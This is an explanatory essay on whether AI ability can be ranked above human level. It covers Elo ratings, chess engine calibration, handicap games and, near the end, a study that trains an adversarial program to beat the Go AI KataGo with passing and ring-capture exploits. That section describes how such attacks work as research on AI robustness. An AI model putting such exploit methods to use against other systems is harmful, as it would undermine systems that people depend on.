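# Whether capability can be meaningfully ranked above the human level

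## What a ranking of ability needs, and how Elo ratings work

To call an AI system superhuman is to rank it above people at something. In chess, hardly anyone disputes the ranking. Programs began to defeat the strongest human players in the late 1990s, and a person today has no realistic hope of beating a good one. People have since applied the word to systems that read medical scans or prove theorems, and some now use it for ability in general. Can a system be better than any person in general ability, and if so, by how much?

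"Better than people" can mean three things, each harder to establish than the one before. The weakest claim is about order, for example that a chess engine ranks above a grandmaster. A claim about size, for example that the engine is 800 points better or twice as good, requires a scale on which gaps are meaningful. A claim that a system is better overall requires a rule for weighing its results on different tasks, including any at which it loses to people. A match can establish order, but a thousand more may not establish size, and chess results alone, however many, are weak evidence about who is better overall.

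### What the numbers on a scale can mean

The usual vocabulary for scales comes from the Harvard psychologist Stevens's 1946 paper, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. The paper responded to a British committee that had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, without resolving its disagreement. Stevens counted any assignment of numerals to things according to a rule as measurement, and classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without making them less useful.

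An ordinal scale gives only order. Geologists grade minerals by which scratches which, with talc at 1 and diamond at 10. The squares of those numbers would serve just as well, so it is meaningless to compare the size of the step from 9 to 10 with the step from 1 to 2. On an interval scale, such as Celsius temperature or calendar dates, equal gaps stand for equal differences, but the zero is a convention. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as length or a count of eggs, has a true zero. Only the unit is a free choice, so "twice as long" holds in both inches and centimetres. By Stevens's quick test, a scale is not a ratio scale if adding a constant to every number does no harm, and it is neither a ratio nor an interval scale if squaring every number does no harm.

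Some statisticians dislike the scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected that its modern users, including designers of statistical software, had ignored both the original criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. Stevens was less strict than some of those users. He granted that averaging ordinal scores often leads to fruitful results, but warned that the averages go wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Ranking machines against people requires only a modest part of the scheme, the principle that "twice as good" is not a fact about the players if relabelling the scores, in a way nobody has grounds to reject, would turn it into "four times as good".

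These types are easy to mix up when interpreting test scores. FrontierMath is a set of 300 mathematics problems that most people would find very hard. A model that solves half of them has solved one and a half times as many as a model that solves a third, which is a valid ratio of problems solved. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that the scores support at most an order of mathematical ability, in which the higher scorer is probably better at mathematics. The percentage would be the same whether the extra problems were slightly harder than the rest or enormously harder. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, asks for a unit that always represents the same difference in capability, as a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature, and argues that no existing measure of AI capability has one.

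A total order, such as height, places any two people as higher, lower or level, while a partial order leaves some pairs unranked. For example, if A ranks above B only when A is at least as tall and at least as heavy, a tall, thin person can't be ranked against a short, heavy one. Abilities often form a partial order. A pocket calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic and worse than everyone at conversation. Unless one side dominates, meaning it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one, someone has to choose how much each task counts, and that choice can decide the result. If one system scores 90 and 40 on two tests and another scores 60 on both, the first leads by 65 to 60 when the tests count equally but trails by about 57 to 60 when the second test counts double.

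### From winning odds to a rating

Ranking players at a single game avoids the problem of weighting tasks, since there is only one task and it produces a result. But this gives a total order only if "beats" is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. If C beats A instead, none of the three can be ranked first.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that odds multiply, which is a stricter condition than transitivity. If Ann beats Ben twice for every loss, and Ben beats Cara three times for every loss, then Ann should beat Cara six times for every loss. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked it out for chess in 1928; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. One of the derivations the paper collects, due to the statistician I. J. Good, starts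 from the idea that odds multiply.

That assumption is enough to give each player a single number. Pick any player as the yardstick, and let the strength $\pi_i$ of player $i$ be the odds that $i$ beats the yardstick. Because odds multiply, the odds that $i$ beats $j$ are $\pi_i/\pi_j$, and the probability is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

Strengths multiply, which makes them awkward to read, and Elo ratings put them on a logarithmic scale where they add: $R = 400\log_{10}\pi + c$, with $c$ any constant. Substituting this into the formula above gives the expected score of player A against player B:

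$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

The expected score counts a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Between equals it is 0.5. A player who is 200 points ahead has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-0.5})$, about 0.76, and a player 400 points ahead has $1/(1+0.1)$, about 0.91. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The 400 and the 10 are conventions, as *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026) notes, and other choices would give the same predictions in different units. (Put a test question in the place of the opponent and nearly the same equation becomes the simplest case of item response theory, which estimates ability from right and wrong answers.)

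Nobody knows the true strengths, so a rating system has to estimate them from results. The physicist Arpad Elo, himself a strong player, devised his method for the US Chess Federation around 1960. After each game, a player's rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A),$$

where $S_A$ is the actual score and $K$ sets how fast ratings move. The current rules of FIDE (2023), the International Chess Federation, set $K$ at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players and 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. Take a player on 1500 who meets one on 1700, both with $K = 20$. The weaker player's expected score is 0.24, so a win brings 15.2 points, a draw 5.2, and a loss costs 4.8. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount the other way. A rating settles down when a player scores, on average, what it predicts.

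Ratings settle down only approximately. According to Flying Colours Maths' *Dictionary of Mathematical Eponymy*, Elo compared rating players in 1962 to measuring the position of a cork bobbing on rough water, with a yardstick on a rope that sways in the wind. The method has a firmer basis than this suggests. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, proves that with the logistic curve above, the update rule is a standard statistical procedure that moves the ratings after each game towards the values that would make the observed results most probable. The proof works only for that curve. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, used the normal curve, for which the match is approximate, but Szczecinski thinks the difference is unimportant in practice.

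### No zero, and trouble at the far end

Adding 1000 to every rating leaves the difference $R_B - R_A$ unchanged, so every expected score also stays the same. By Stevens's test, Elo is therefore not a ratio scale. A player rated 2800 is not twice as good as a player rated 1400, since the same two players would be rated 3800 and 2400 after the shift. The number on which a rating system is centered is arbitrary. Arpad Elo aimed to put the median member of the US Chess Federation at 1500, according to course notes from the University at Buffalo, while *ArtifactArena* (2026), a contest between artifacts that AI models have built, fixes its mean at 1000. A 1500 in one rating pool, a set of players linked by games, has no relation to a 1500 in another pool.

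Raising some ratings more than others changes players' expected scores. In March 2024, according to FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024), every player rated between 1000 and 2000 received a one-time increase because low-rated players had been scoring better than their ratings predicted. The increase was 40 percent of the player's distance to 2000. A player rated 1500 therefore moved to 1700, and one rated 1900 moved to 1940. The gap between them fell from 400 points to 240, and the stronger player's expected score fell from 0.91 to 0.80.

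Differences in Elo are therefore meaningful, and "twice as strong" can also be given a definite meaning. The underlying strengths $\pi$ have a true zero (a player who always loses), and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent. This adds about 120 Elo points, wherever the player starts. It is doubtful, though, that anyone means doubled odds by "twice as good at chess".

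That meaning becomes less reliable as the gap widens, and a claim of far-superhuman ability needs a wide gap. FIDE's official conversion table, which descends from Elo's own curve, agrees with the logistic formula at 200 points. At 400 points, the table gives an expected score of 0.92 and the formula gives 0.91. For a player who scores 99 percent, the table gives a lead of 677 points and the formula gives 798. For a perfect score, FIDE calls the rating difference "necessarily indeterminate" and prints 800 as a notional figure. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition that estimated strengths are finite only if, however one divides the players into two groups, each group contains someone who has beaten someone in the other. If every machine won every game against every person, the games would clearly show that the machines were stronger but would put no upper limit on the gap.

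Even at moderate distances, the equal intervals depend on odds multiplying, and in practice the odds don't quite multiply. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight collections of results, including chess with 185,000 players and Go with 426,000. They estimated strengths from a random part of the games, then checked whether adding both players' estimates as extra information improved the fit to the rest. If the Bradley–Terry model held, any improvement would be due to chance. The model failed on all eight collections, though one needed a variant of the test.

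With that many games, a test can detect a very slight misfit, so the failures alone are not a reason to reject Elo. On tennis results, Elo predicted better than a method that tracked each pair of players separately, with an average error of 0.624 compared with 0.682. Coin-flip guesses would get 0.693. Tang and colleagues attribute Elo's advantage to sparse data. When most pairs have rarely met, a simple model that is slightly wrong predicts better than a flexible one with too little to learn from. In the card game Hearthstone, where 27 entrants had played thousands of games each, a richer model that allows for cycles predicted better than Elo. Tang and colleagues also caution that under some ways of pairing opponents, Elo can rank entrants in the wrong order, even in a game with no cycles.

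### Grades of ability relative to people

Most discussions of machines and people describe ability in words rather than in numbers, as chess does. The article *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* on Arbital, a wiki with many articles on AI alignment, arranges such words into grades within a single domain.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing its human operators cannot | Computer chess in 1966, against a master |
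| Infrahuman | Definitely weaker, with some surprising moves | Computer chess in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | Wins some, loses some | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | Level with exceptionally able people | Computer chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Computer chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing | Computer chess around 2016 |
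| Strongly superhuman | Better by orders of magnitude, or in ways people do not understand | Speed of arithmetic; the first signs in Go in 2017 |
| Optimal | Perfect play | Computer checkers in 2007 |

The date for "efficient" is tentative. It rests on the impression that human-engine teams had begun to lose to engines playing alone, and the Arbital page includes a request for a citation. The human reference group, meaning the people a machine is compared with, also changes between examples. The 1991 home computer is par-human compared with a strong amateur, but it would presumably have been infrahuman compared with the master in the earlier rows.

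The grades also don't form a single scale. A perfect program for noughts and crosses is optimal but not superhuman, because a person can quickly learn to play perfectly and draw against it. In arithmetic, by contrast, the highest possible speed is billions of times above the human level. A program can also be strongly superhuman without being efficient, if its play astonishes masters but still includes the odd move that a master can see is wrong. Arbital discourages the term "human-equivalent" because it suggests a human balance of abilities, with conversation and arithmetic at about the same level, which no machine is likely to have.

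All of these grades apply within one domain. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) extends them to ability as a whole and distinguishes two levels of "superhuman". A weakly superhuman system beats all people most of the time and most people all of the time, while a strongly superhuman one beats everyone by a significant margin. A superintelligence is then a system that is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. The definition allows for optimality because games like noughts and crosses have a ceiling on performance. The statistician Good had earlier described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Definitions of this kind don't require weighting the domains, because the machine has to be the best, or optimal, in all of them. But a system that is far ahead of people in a hundred domains and slightly behind in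 one does not qualify, and these definitions provide no way to rank it against a person overall.

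## Chess: engines rated far above the world champion

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games, after losing a first match to him the year before. The match was a weak measurement of their relative strength, although people remember it as the moment when machines overtook them at chess. A score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of 58 Elo points, and Kasparov would have won the match if one of Deep Blue's two wins had been a loss.

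The lead that people quote today is about fifteen times as large. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine (a program that chooses chess moves) on ordinary processors, stood at about 3650 in November 2026 on the main list of CCRL, a group of volunteers who play engines against one another. Magnus Carlsen topped the human list in January with 2840, according to Offsideplus.az's *FIDE has announced the first rating list of the new year* (2026). The world champion is a different player, Gukesh Dommaraju. On 30 November, as ChessBase's *World Championship Game 6* (2026) reported, he was two points behind his challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, with eight games of their title match left. Their peak ratings are 2794 and 2782, so whoever wins, the engine's number is about 860 points above the champion's best. Putting that gap into the Elo formula gives the person an expected score of

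$$\frac{1}{1+10^{860/400}} \approx 0.007,$$

or 0.7 points per hundred games. That would be one or two draws and otherwise only losses. For Carlsen, at 2840, the formula gives 0.9 points. Both predictions subtract a number on one list from a number on another, and the two lists have no games in common.

### Two rating pools and an old link

Engine ratings are based on an enormous number of games. Stockfish's developers alone have played more than ten billion between versions of the program to decide which changes to keep. CCRL's testers scale thinking time to the speed of one reference processor (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*), so a rating describes a program running at a particular speed. Games between engines determine the differences between their ratings but not the overall level, which is arbitrary in any Elo pool. Setting that level for a comparison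 with people requires games between engines and people.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association, or SSDF, published a rating list of chess engines from 1984 until the end of 2023. Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* records seven times when the association adjusted the whole list to match human ratings. It subtracted 49 points and then 23 more in 1985, smaller amounts in each of the next three years, about 70 in 1989, and 100 in 2000, when the top programs again looked too high compared with people. The seven corrections, all downward, total about 280 points.

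The correction in 2000 was the last, and the top program finished that year on 2607. In May 2023, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), the engine Lc0 became the first to pass 3600, with 3610 after 297 games. The thousand-point rise came entirely from games between programs. In an archived forum post, Albert Silver argued that a program's rating on such a list gives its chances against other programs on the list and has nothing to do with its chances against people. That seems too strict. If one program beats grandmasters and a second program easily beats the first, the second will very probably beat grandmasters too, though how heavily is much less certain.

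An error in the link between engine and human ratings shifts every engine's rating by the same amount. If CCRL ratings are 200 points too high for comparison with human ratings, the champion's expected score against Stockfish rises from 0.7 to 2.2 points per hundred games. If they are 200 points too low, it falls to 0.2. Neither error changes Stockfish's expected score against other engines, so more engine games would not reveal it. Stockfish would still rank above the champion even if CCRL ratings were 800 points too high.

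The lists' rating scales may also be stretched, which is harder to correct than a shift. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has also worked on engines, compared CCRL with a second engine list, CEGT, in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* The two lists roughly agreed near 3500, but for engines about as good as strong amateurs, CCRL's ratings were higher by perhaps 200 to 250 points. He attributed this to the different programs the lists use to turn results into ratings. The rating gap between a strong amateur and the best engine therefore depends on which program a list uses.

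In *CCRL scaling versus human player* (2019), the forum member Kai Laskos answered xr_a_y with a rule of thumb for converting ratings on one of CCRL's faster lists to human ratings. The rule multiplies a rating's distance from 2800 by 0.7, so an engine rating of 2300 becomes a human rating of 2450. Laskos proposed it for engines well below the champion. If it also applied above 2800, Stockfish's 3650 would become about 3400, and the champion could expect to score three points per hundred games against it. In *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, another forum member objected that any linear conversion is improbable because engines and people play so differently, and added that there are too few human games above 2800 to check one.

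A program's ratings on different lists can differ widely. In *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating*, Kaufman, posting as lkaufman, asked in 2022 about a program rated 1009 on CCRL's list for blitz (games of a few minutes) and reportedly 2050 in blitz on the website Lichess. Ratings also differ between CCRL's own lists. In September 2026, Banks gave Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in one variant of chess with a shuffled back row and 3829 in another.

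Letting Stockfish into the human pool would not settle how high it should be rated. At the top of the human list, $K$ is 10, so with a gap of 860 points the engine would gain 0.07 points for each win and lose 4.9 for each draw. Its rating would depend on whether it drew once in 70 games or once in 200. Under FIDE's earlier, cruder rules, a top player gained 0.8 points for beating anyone more than 400 points lower, however wide the gap, so the rating of an engine that always won would have risen without limit. *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025) reports that FIDE introduced a special rule after the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura gained points this way.

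### The ceiling

However strong engines become, they can't play better than perfectly. The computer scientist Edward Felten used this fact in 2018, in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, to argue that the steady rise in engine ratings would soon end. In every chess position at least one move leads to the best result still available. Imagine a player, Alice, who misses such a move one time in a hundred, and suppose that she makes fifty moves a game. She errs about once every two games. Felten assumed that she plays the other half of her games without error, and in those she does as well as a perfect opponent would, which is worth half a point per game on average. Even if she loses every game in which she errs, she scores 25 percent against perfection. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 25 percent is about 190 points behind, so the perfect player's rating can't be much more than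 that above Alice's. (If her errors fall at random, some games contain two and more games contain none. About 61 percent are then flawless, and the gap shrinks to 145 points.)

There is a chess rating that no player can exceed. Felten, citing the computer scientist Ken Regan, put it at around 3600, when Stockfish was at about 3400 and DeepMind's AlphaZero perhaps at 3500. Ratings had been rising by about 50 points a year, and Felten expected them to level off within a few years.

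Ratings on the Swedish list did flatten. The top rating rose by an average of 54 points a year from 1984 to 2020, but by only 84 points in total over the five years from the end of 2018 to the end of 2023. Engines have since passed 3600 on several lists, but this doesn't refute Regan's estimate, which was based on the quality of moves and used the human rating scale. Each list sets its own overall level, which could easily be off by 100 points.

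This argument is incomplete, though, because it limits only how badly a strong player can do against a perfect one, while a rating reflects results against everybody. In most positions several moves preserve a draw, and a perfect player who picked among them at random would let many weaker opponents draw. A slightly imperfect player who set them harder problems could score more points against the same opponents and earn a higher rating. Something like this happened in the tenth season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), where Stockfish did not lose a game but came third because it had not beaten enough of the weaker engines. The rating of perfect play therefore depends on which perfect player is being rated and which opponents it faces.

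Near the ceiling of playing strength, most games are draws. Leading versions of the engines Stockfish and Komodo drew between 48 and 60 percent of their games in 2015 and 2016, according to the forum thread *CCRL draw percentage?*. When AlphaZero beat Stockfish over 100 games from the normal starting position in 2017, 72 of the games were draws. In *Diary STC rating list*, Schröder (2026) ran 27,000 games for a new version of Stockfish, which won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358. Its score of 64 percent puts it only 100 rating points above its opponents. On a list from the following month, in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, the engines in fifth to tenth place drew between 61 and 67 percent of their games.

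Draws compress rating differences. If two engines draw 98 games out of a hundred and the better one wins the other two, it leads by 7 points, even if it analyses every position far more deeply. To widen the gap, testers start games from positions in which one side already has the better chances. Pohl publishes a widely used collection of these, called UHO ("unbalanced human openings"), in *Home of famous UHO openings and EAS Ratinglist*. Testers usually play each opening twice with colours reversed, so that each engine gets the better side once. A clearly stronger engine wins with the advantage and draws without it. The imbalance is large enough that on Pohl's list the engine Alexandria took 47.4 percent of the available points, about 36 percentage points of that as White and fewer than 12 as Black.

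Playing engines against each other from chosen openings is a sensible way to find out which is better, but the size of the lead depends partly on which openings the tester chooses. Two strong engines finish within a few points of each other from quiet openings and further apart from openings on the edge between a draw and a win, and nothing in chess makes either set the correct measure of the gap.

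A smaller game can avoid some of these problems. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and rated 2,800 saved versions of them using about 700 million games. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards of this size. Jones set its rating to zero, so a network rated −50 was almost perfect, and the best networks matched MoHex.

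With perfect play fixed at zero, each rating measures how far a player is from perfect, which engine ratings in chess do not. The scale also shows how much room each game has between random and perfect play. That gap grew by 500 points with each increase in board size, and Jones treats it as a property of the game itself. A person who had mastered a tiny board would be rated zero, the same as the best machine, and no machine could rank higher.

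Chess has no equivalent of the Hex program MoHex to provide a standard of perfect play. Complete tables of perfect play exist only for positions with seven pieces or fewer, counting both kings. A correspondence-chess master who commented on Felten's post suggested testing engines on these positions without access to the tables and counting their mistakes. That would measure how far engines are from perfect play only in endgames, which are a small part of chess.

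### Starting a rook down

Handicap games can measure an engine's margin over people directly, without a chain of engines in between, if the handicap is large enough to put the result in doubt. The stronger side gives "odds" by starting without one or more of its pieces. In 2014 Stockfish started without a pawn and let Nakamura, then rated 2798, play White. It still won 1½ to ½ over two games.

Most of the recent odds games involve Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on a neural network. Volunteers have trained versions of it to play with pieces missing. They arranged a match with the grandmaster David Navara in March 2024, and by December 2025 their programs had played over a million odds games on Lichess. The table lists some results from early 2025 and since December 2025. A performance rating is the rating at which a player's expected score against the same opponents equals their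 actual score.

| Leela's handicap | Time for each player | Opponents | Leela's result | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Alex Lenderman, about 2500 | 19 wins, 3 draws, 2 losses | About 2800 |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move (most games) | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | 2909 |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Club and master players, average 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | 2321 |
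| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Mostly international masters and grandmasters, over 400 games | Only one opponent with a plus score | About 2614 |

The slow games at rook odds are the most informative, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes them. On 29 November 2025, 19 players competed for prize money at a Jerusalem chess club. Most played on real boards and entered their moves online, and the setting ruled out computer help. Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to 12 games running at once. Of the 38 games, 31 were at rook odds. Leela's performance rating against the titled players was 2417, about the level of an international master.

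Two features of the event probably lowered Leela's measured performance. Twelve of the 17 players who received a rook were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often better than their ratings, which would put Leela's true performance above 2321. Leela's settings also assume an opponent strong enough to score 50 percent at the odds, so it often allowed an early draw by repetition, which weaker players accepted. The report estimates that an even match in slow chess would need an opponent rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. The Jerusalem event provides little evidence for the second figure, because Leela played only two games there at knight odds, winning both.

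Engines' lead over people depends heavily on the time limit. Playing without a rook, Leela performed at 2909 in blitz and 2321 in slow chess, a difference of nearly 600 points. According to the report, the extra time usually makes a difference of around 500 points. Any estimate of engines' lead therefore needs to specify the time limit. When an engine answers in a second or two, most of the difference between blitz and slow chess comes from how long the person gets to think.

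An engine's rating also depends on the rating pool used to calculate it. Kaufman's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to beat Leela over 30 blitz games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, who is rated over 2700 in blitz, won by 20 to 14. Kaufman then calculated Leela's performance in the same games from its opponents' ratings in four different pools, and the results spanned 454 points: 2614 for FIDE slow chess, 2582 for FIDE blitz, 2860 for Lichess blitz and 3036 for Chess.com blitz.

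Leela's wins in these games depend on its opponents' mistakes, which affects what the games measure. When it starts a rook down, every move loses against perfect play, so in theory no move is better than another. The program has to choose moves that a person is likely to answer wrongly, and its developers have tuned both the networks and the search to find them. In Jerusalem it kept positions so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something. In the queen-for-knight games it often closed the position, which made the extra material hard to use. A commenter on the odds project noted that the special versions are weaker at tactics than the normal one and can fail to win won endgames, though people rarely take advantage.

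Kaufman says that about a decade ago the best engine was roughly level with ordinary grandmasters in blitz at knight odds. The handicap has since grown to a rook and beyond. The increase comes partly from stronger chess and partly from better exploitation of human mistakes, and the results don't separate the two. According to the Jerusalem report, recent progress at rook odds came from changes to the search, while the network had been the same for a year. The matches therefore set a lower bound on how much a machine can give away and still beat people. They are weak evidence about Stockfish, which nobody has tuned in this way, and they don't show how far engines are from perfect play.

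### Rating the moves instead of the results

Another way to put people and engines on one scale is to judge their moves instead of their results. Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko of the University of Ljubljana did this for world champions in 2006, and the general method has stayed much the same. An engine evaluates each position in a player's games and picks its preferred move. The analyst records how much worse the player's move is, usually in fractions of a pawn, and averages this error over many positions. Doing this for players with known ratings gives a curve relating average error to rating. The analyst can then use the curve to assign a rating to anyone whose moves survive, including players who died before ratings existed. Extending the curve to zero error gives an estimated rating for perfect play, and Regan's figure of 3600 depends on this sort of extrapolation.

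The method works fairly well where there are data. In 2017 Jean-Marc Alliot used Stockfish to analyse 26,000 games by world champions, and his model predicted the results of games between them better than Elo ratings did. For players stronger than the best humans, the method relies on several assumptions. One is that the judging engine is accurate enough that when it disagrees with a player, the player is wrong. This fails when the player is as good as the engine; Stockfish, for example, would find almost no errors in its own play. Another is that the curve continues in the same way above 2800, where there are hardly any human games to fit it to.

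Rating players by their moves also assumes that an error counts the same wherever it occurs. This favors cautious players, who make fewer mistakes because they steer for simple positions. For this reason, Kaufman left out drawn games when he rated past champions by their moves in 2023. He estimated 2858 for Carlsen at his peak, while a similar system at Chess.com projected 2961.

Leela's odds games show the problem most clearly. The Jerusalem report used Stockfish 17.1 to check the human players' moves and rated them with Lichess's accuracy score. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97 percent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent because Leela had steered them into positions where a few errors were enough to lose. A method that scores each player's moves against an ideal does not measure how difficult Leela made its opponents' task, although that is how it won.

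### Whether an engine is infinitely better

If an engine won every game against people, its best-fitting Elo lead over them would be infinite. Lewis doubts that never losing to people makes an engine infinitely better at chess. He is surely right, since a new engine that also won every game against people would have the same infinite lead, even if the old engine beat it every time.

The rating gap between the champion and Stockfish comes out infinite only when the two are compared directly. Hundreds of engines, old and new, fall between them in strength, and each scores some points against the next. Adding up the rating differences gives a finite gap, such as 860 points. Felten's ceiling also implies a finite gap, because an engine that scores a quarter of the points against perfect play has less than 200 rating points left to gain. A handicap can also make an otherwise hopeless match close.

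The size of the gap between Stockfish and the world champion depends on the scale used to measure it. Felten pointed out that players can equally well be compared by the ratio of their underlying strengths, and on that scale a gap of 860 Elo points makes Stockfish about 140 times as strong as the champion. He preferred Elo because chess officials had long used it to divide people into evenly spaced classes, but that is a convention among chess players. A commenter, Sami Liedes, replied that only the order of the players is real and that any number attached to it is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was "arguably correct for chess".

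The odds of winning and the handicap that makes a match even are both real measures of an engine's margin over a human, so Liedes goes a little too far. But these measures are in different units and depend on the conditions of play. By Leela Chess Zero's estimates, an international master rated about 2400 needs a handicap of a rook for an even match in slow games and roughly a queen in blitz.

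## Go: a program that beats professionals and loses to a player amateurs beat

The chess evidence doesn't settle how far engines are ahead of humans, but the ranking is consistent. Engines beat grandmasters, grandmasters beat club players, and engines beat club players too. In Go, the ranking is inconsistent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports training a program that wins nearly every game against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, but is otherwise a poor player that amateurs beat.

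In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The program KataGo learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores those moves. Search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

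### How far KataGo stands above professionals

Wang and colleagues placed KataGo on the human scale through a chain of comparisons, like the one linking engine and human ratings in chess. The chain starts with ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. They assumed it would beat the best player alive at least nine times in ten, although 20 straight wins support a minimum win rate of only about 83 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The best player was rated 3845 on goratings.org, so their assumption puts ELF OpenGo at 4245 or more. A later version of ELF OpenGo was about 150 points stronger, and an early KataGo network was roughly level with that version.

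Based on games between KataGo's own versions, the 2022 network is rated about 2740 without search, the level of a weak professional. With 512 visits per move it reaches about 4500, more than 600 points above the best human. The lower figure has some independent support, since a slightly older version without search ranks alongside the top 100 European players on the Go server KGS.

Wang and colleagues point out that the chain assumes strength is transitive. Its result also depends heavily on the starting point. When they used similar reasoning to rate a replica of DeepMind's AlphaZero, three starting points gave ratings of 3174, 3419 and 3813. The lowest would place the replica around the world's top 300, and the highest just below the best player. The estimate of KataGo's lead over professionals could therefore be off by hundreds of points, but with thousands of visits per move, the lead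 is very probably larger than such an error.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues call their program an adversary. Its training differed from KataGo's mainly in that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

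The adversary began by playing at random, so it would have lost every game against the full program and learned little. The researchers therefore trained it first against weak early versions of KataGo and moved it to a later version whenever it was winning more than half its games. Once it reached the newest network, they gave KataGo more and more search.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

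A second round of training against this defended KataGo produced a new attack. The adversary sets up a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which amateurs find easy to see. But KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

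The second adversary was trained with 14 percent as much compute as KataGo and less than 2 percent as many games. It won 95.7 percent of 1,052 games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the ordinary version. At ten million visits, when KataGo needs over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

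More search helps KataGo. In eight of ten lost positions that a Go expert picked, 500,000 visits were enough to find a winning move. But when opponents searched more, the adversary adapted by setting traps that take longer to close. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

### The cycle

Against people, the adversary does badly. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it. The team also ran it as a public bot on KGS, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's grade. It was at some disadvantage there, because it predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that this explains its weakness. The results form a loop:

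```
     KataGo   ── beats ──▶  professionals
       ▲                         │
     beats                     beats
       │                         ▼
   adversary  ◀── beats ──    amateurs
```

No set of Elo ratings can describe this loop, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats. The adversary's 97.3 percent score against KataGo implies a rating more than 600 points above KataGo's, at over 5000 on the human scale, while its games against people imply a novice's rating.

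More games would not settle which rating is right. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that when the odds between players fail to multiply as Elo requires, players' final ratings depend on who plays whom. Their proof uses schedules in which only one chain of games connects any two players, so each rating is the sum of the gaps along the chain. An adversary ends up at the top of the list if it plays only KataGo and near the bottom if it plays only amateurs.

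People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 out of 15 against a KataGo bot that was the strongest available on KGS. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would practically never lose to anyone. Others have used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The trained adversary won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, so the programs seem to share a weakness but differ in exactly where it lies.

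### Defences since 2022

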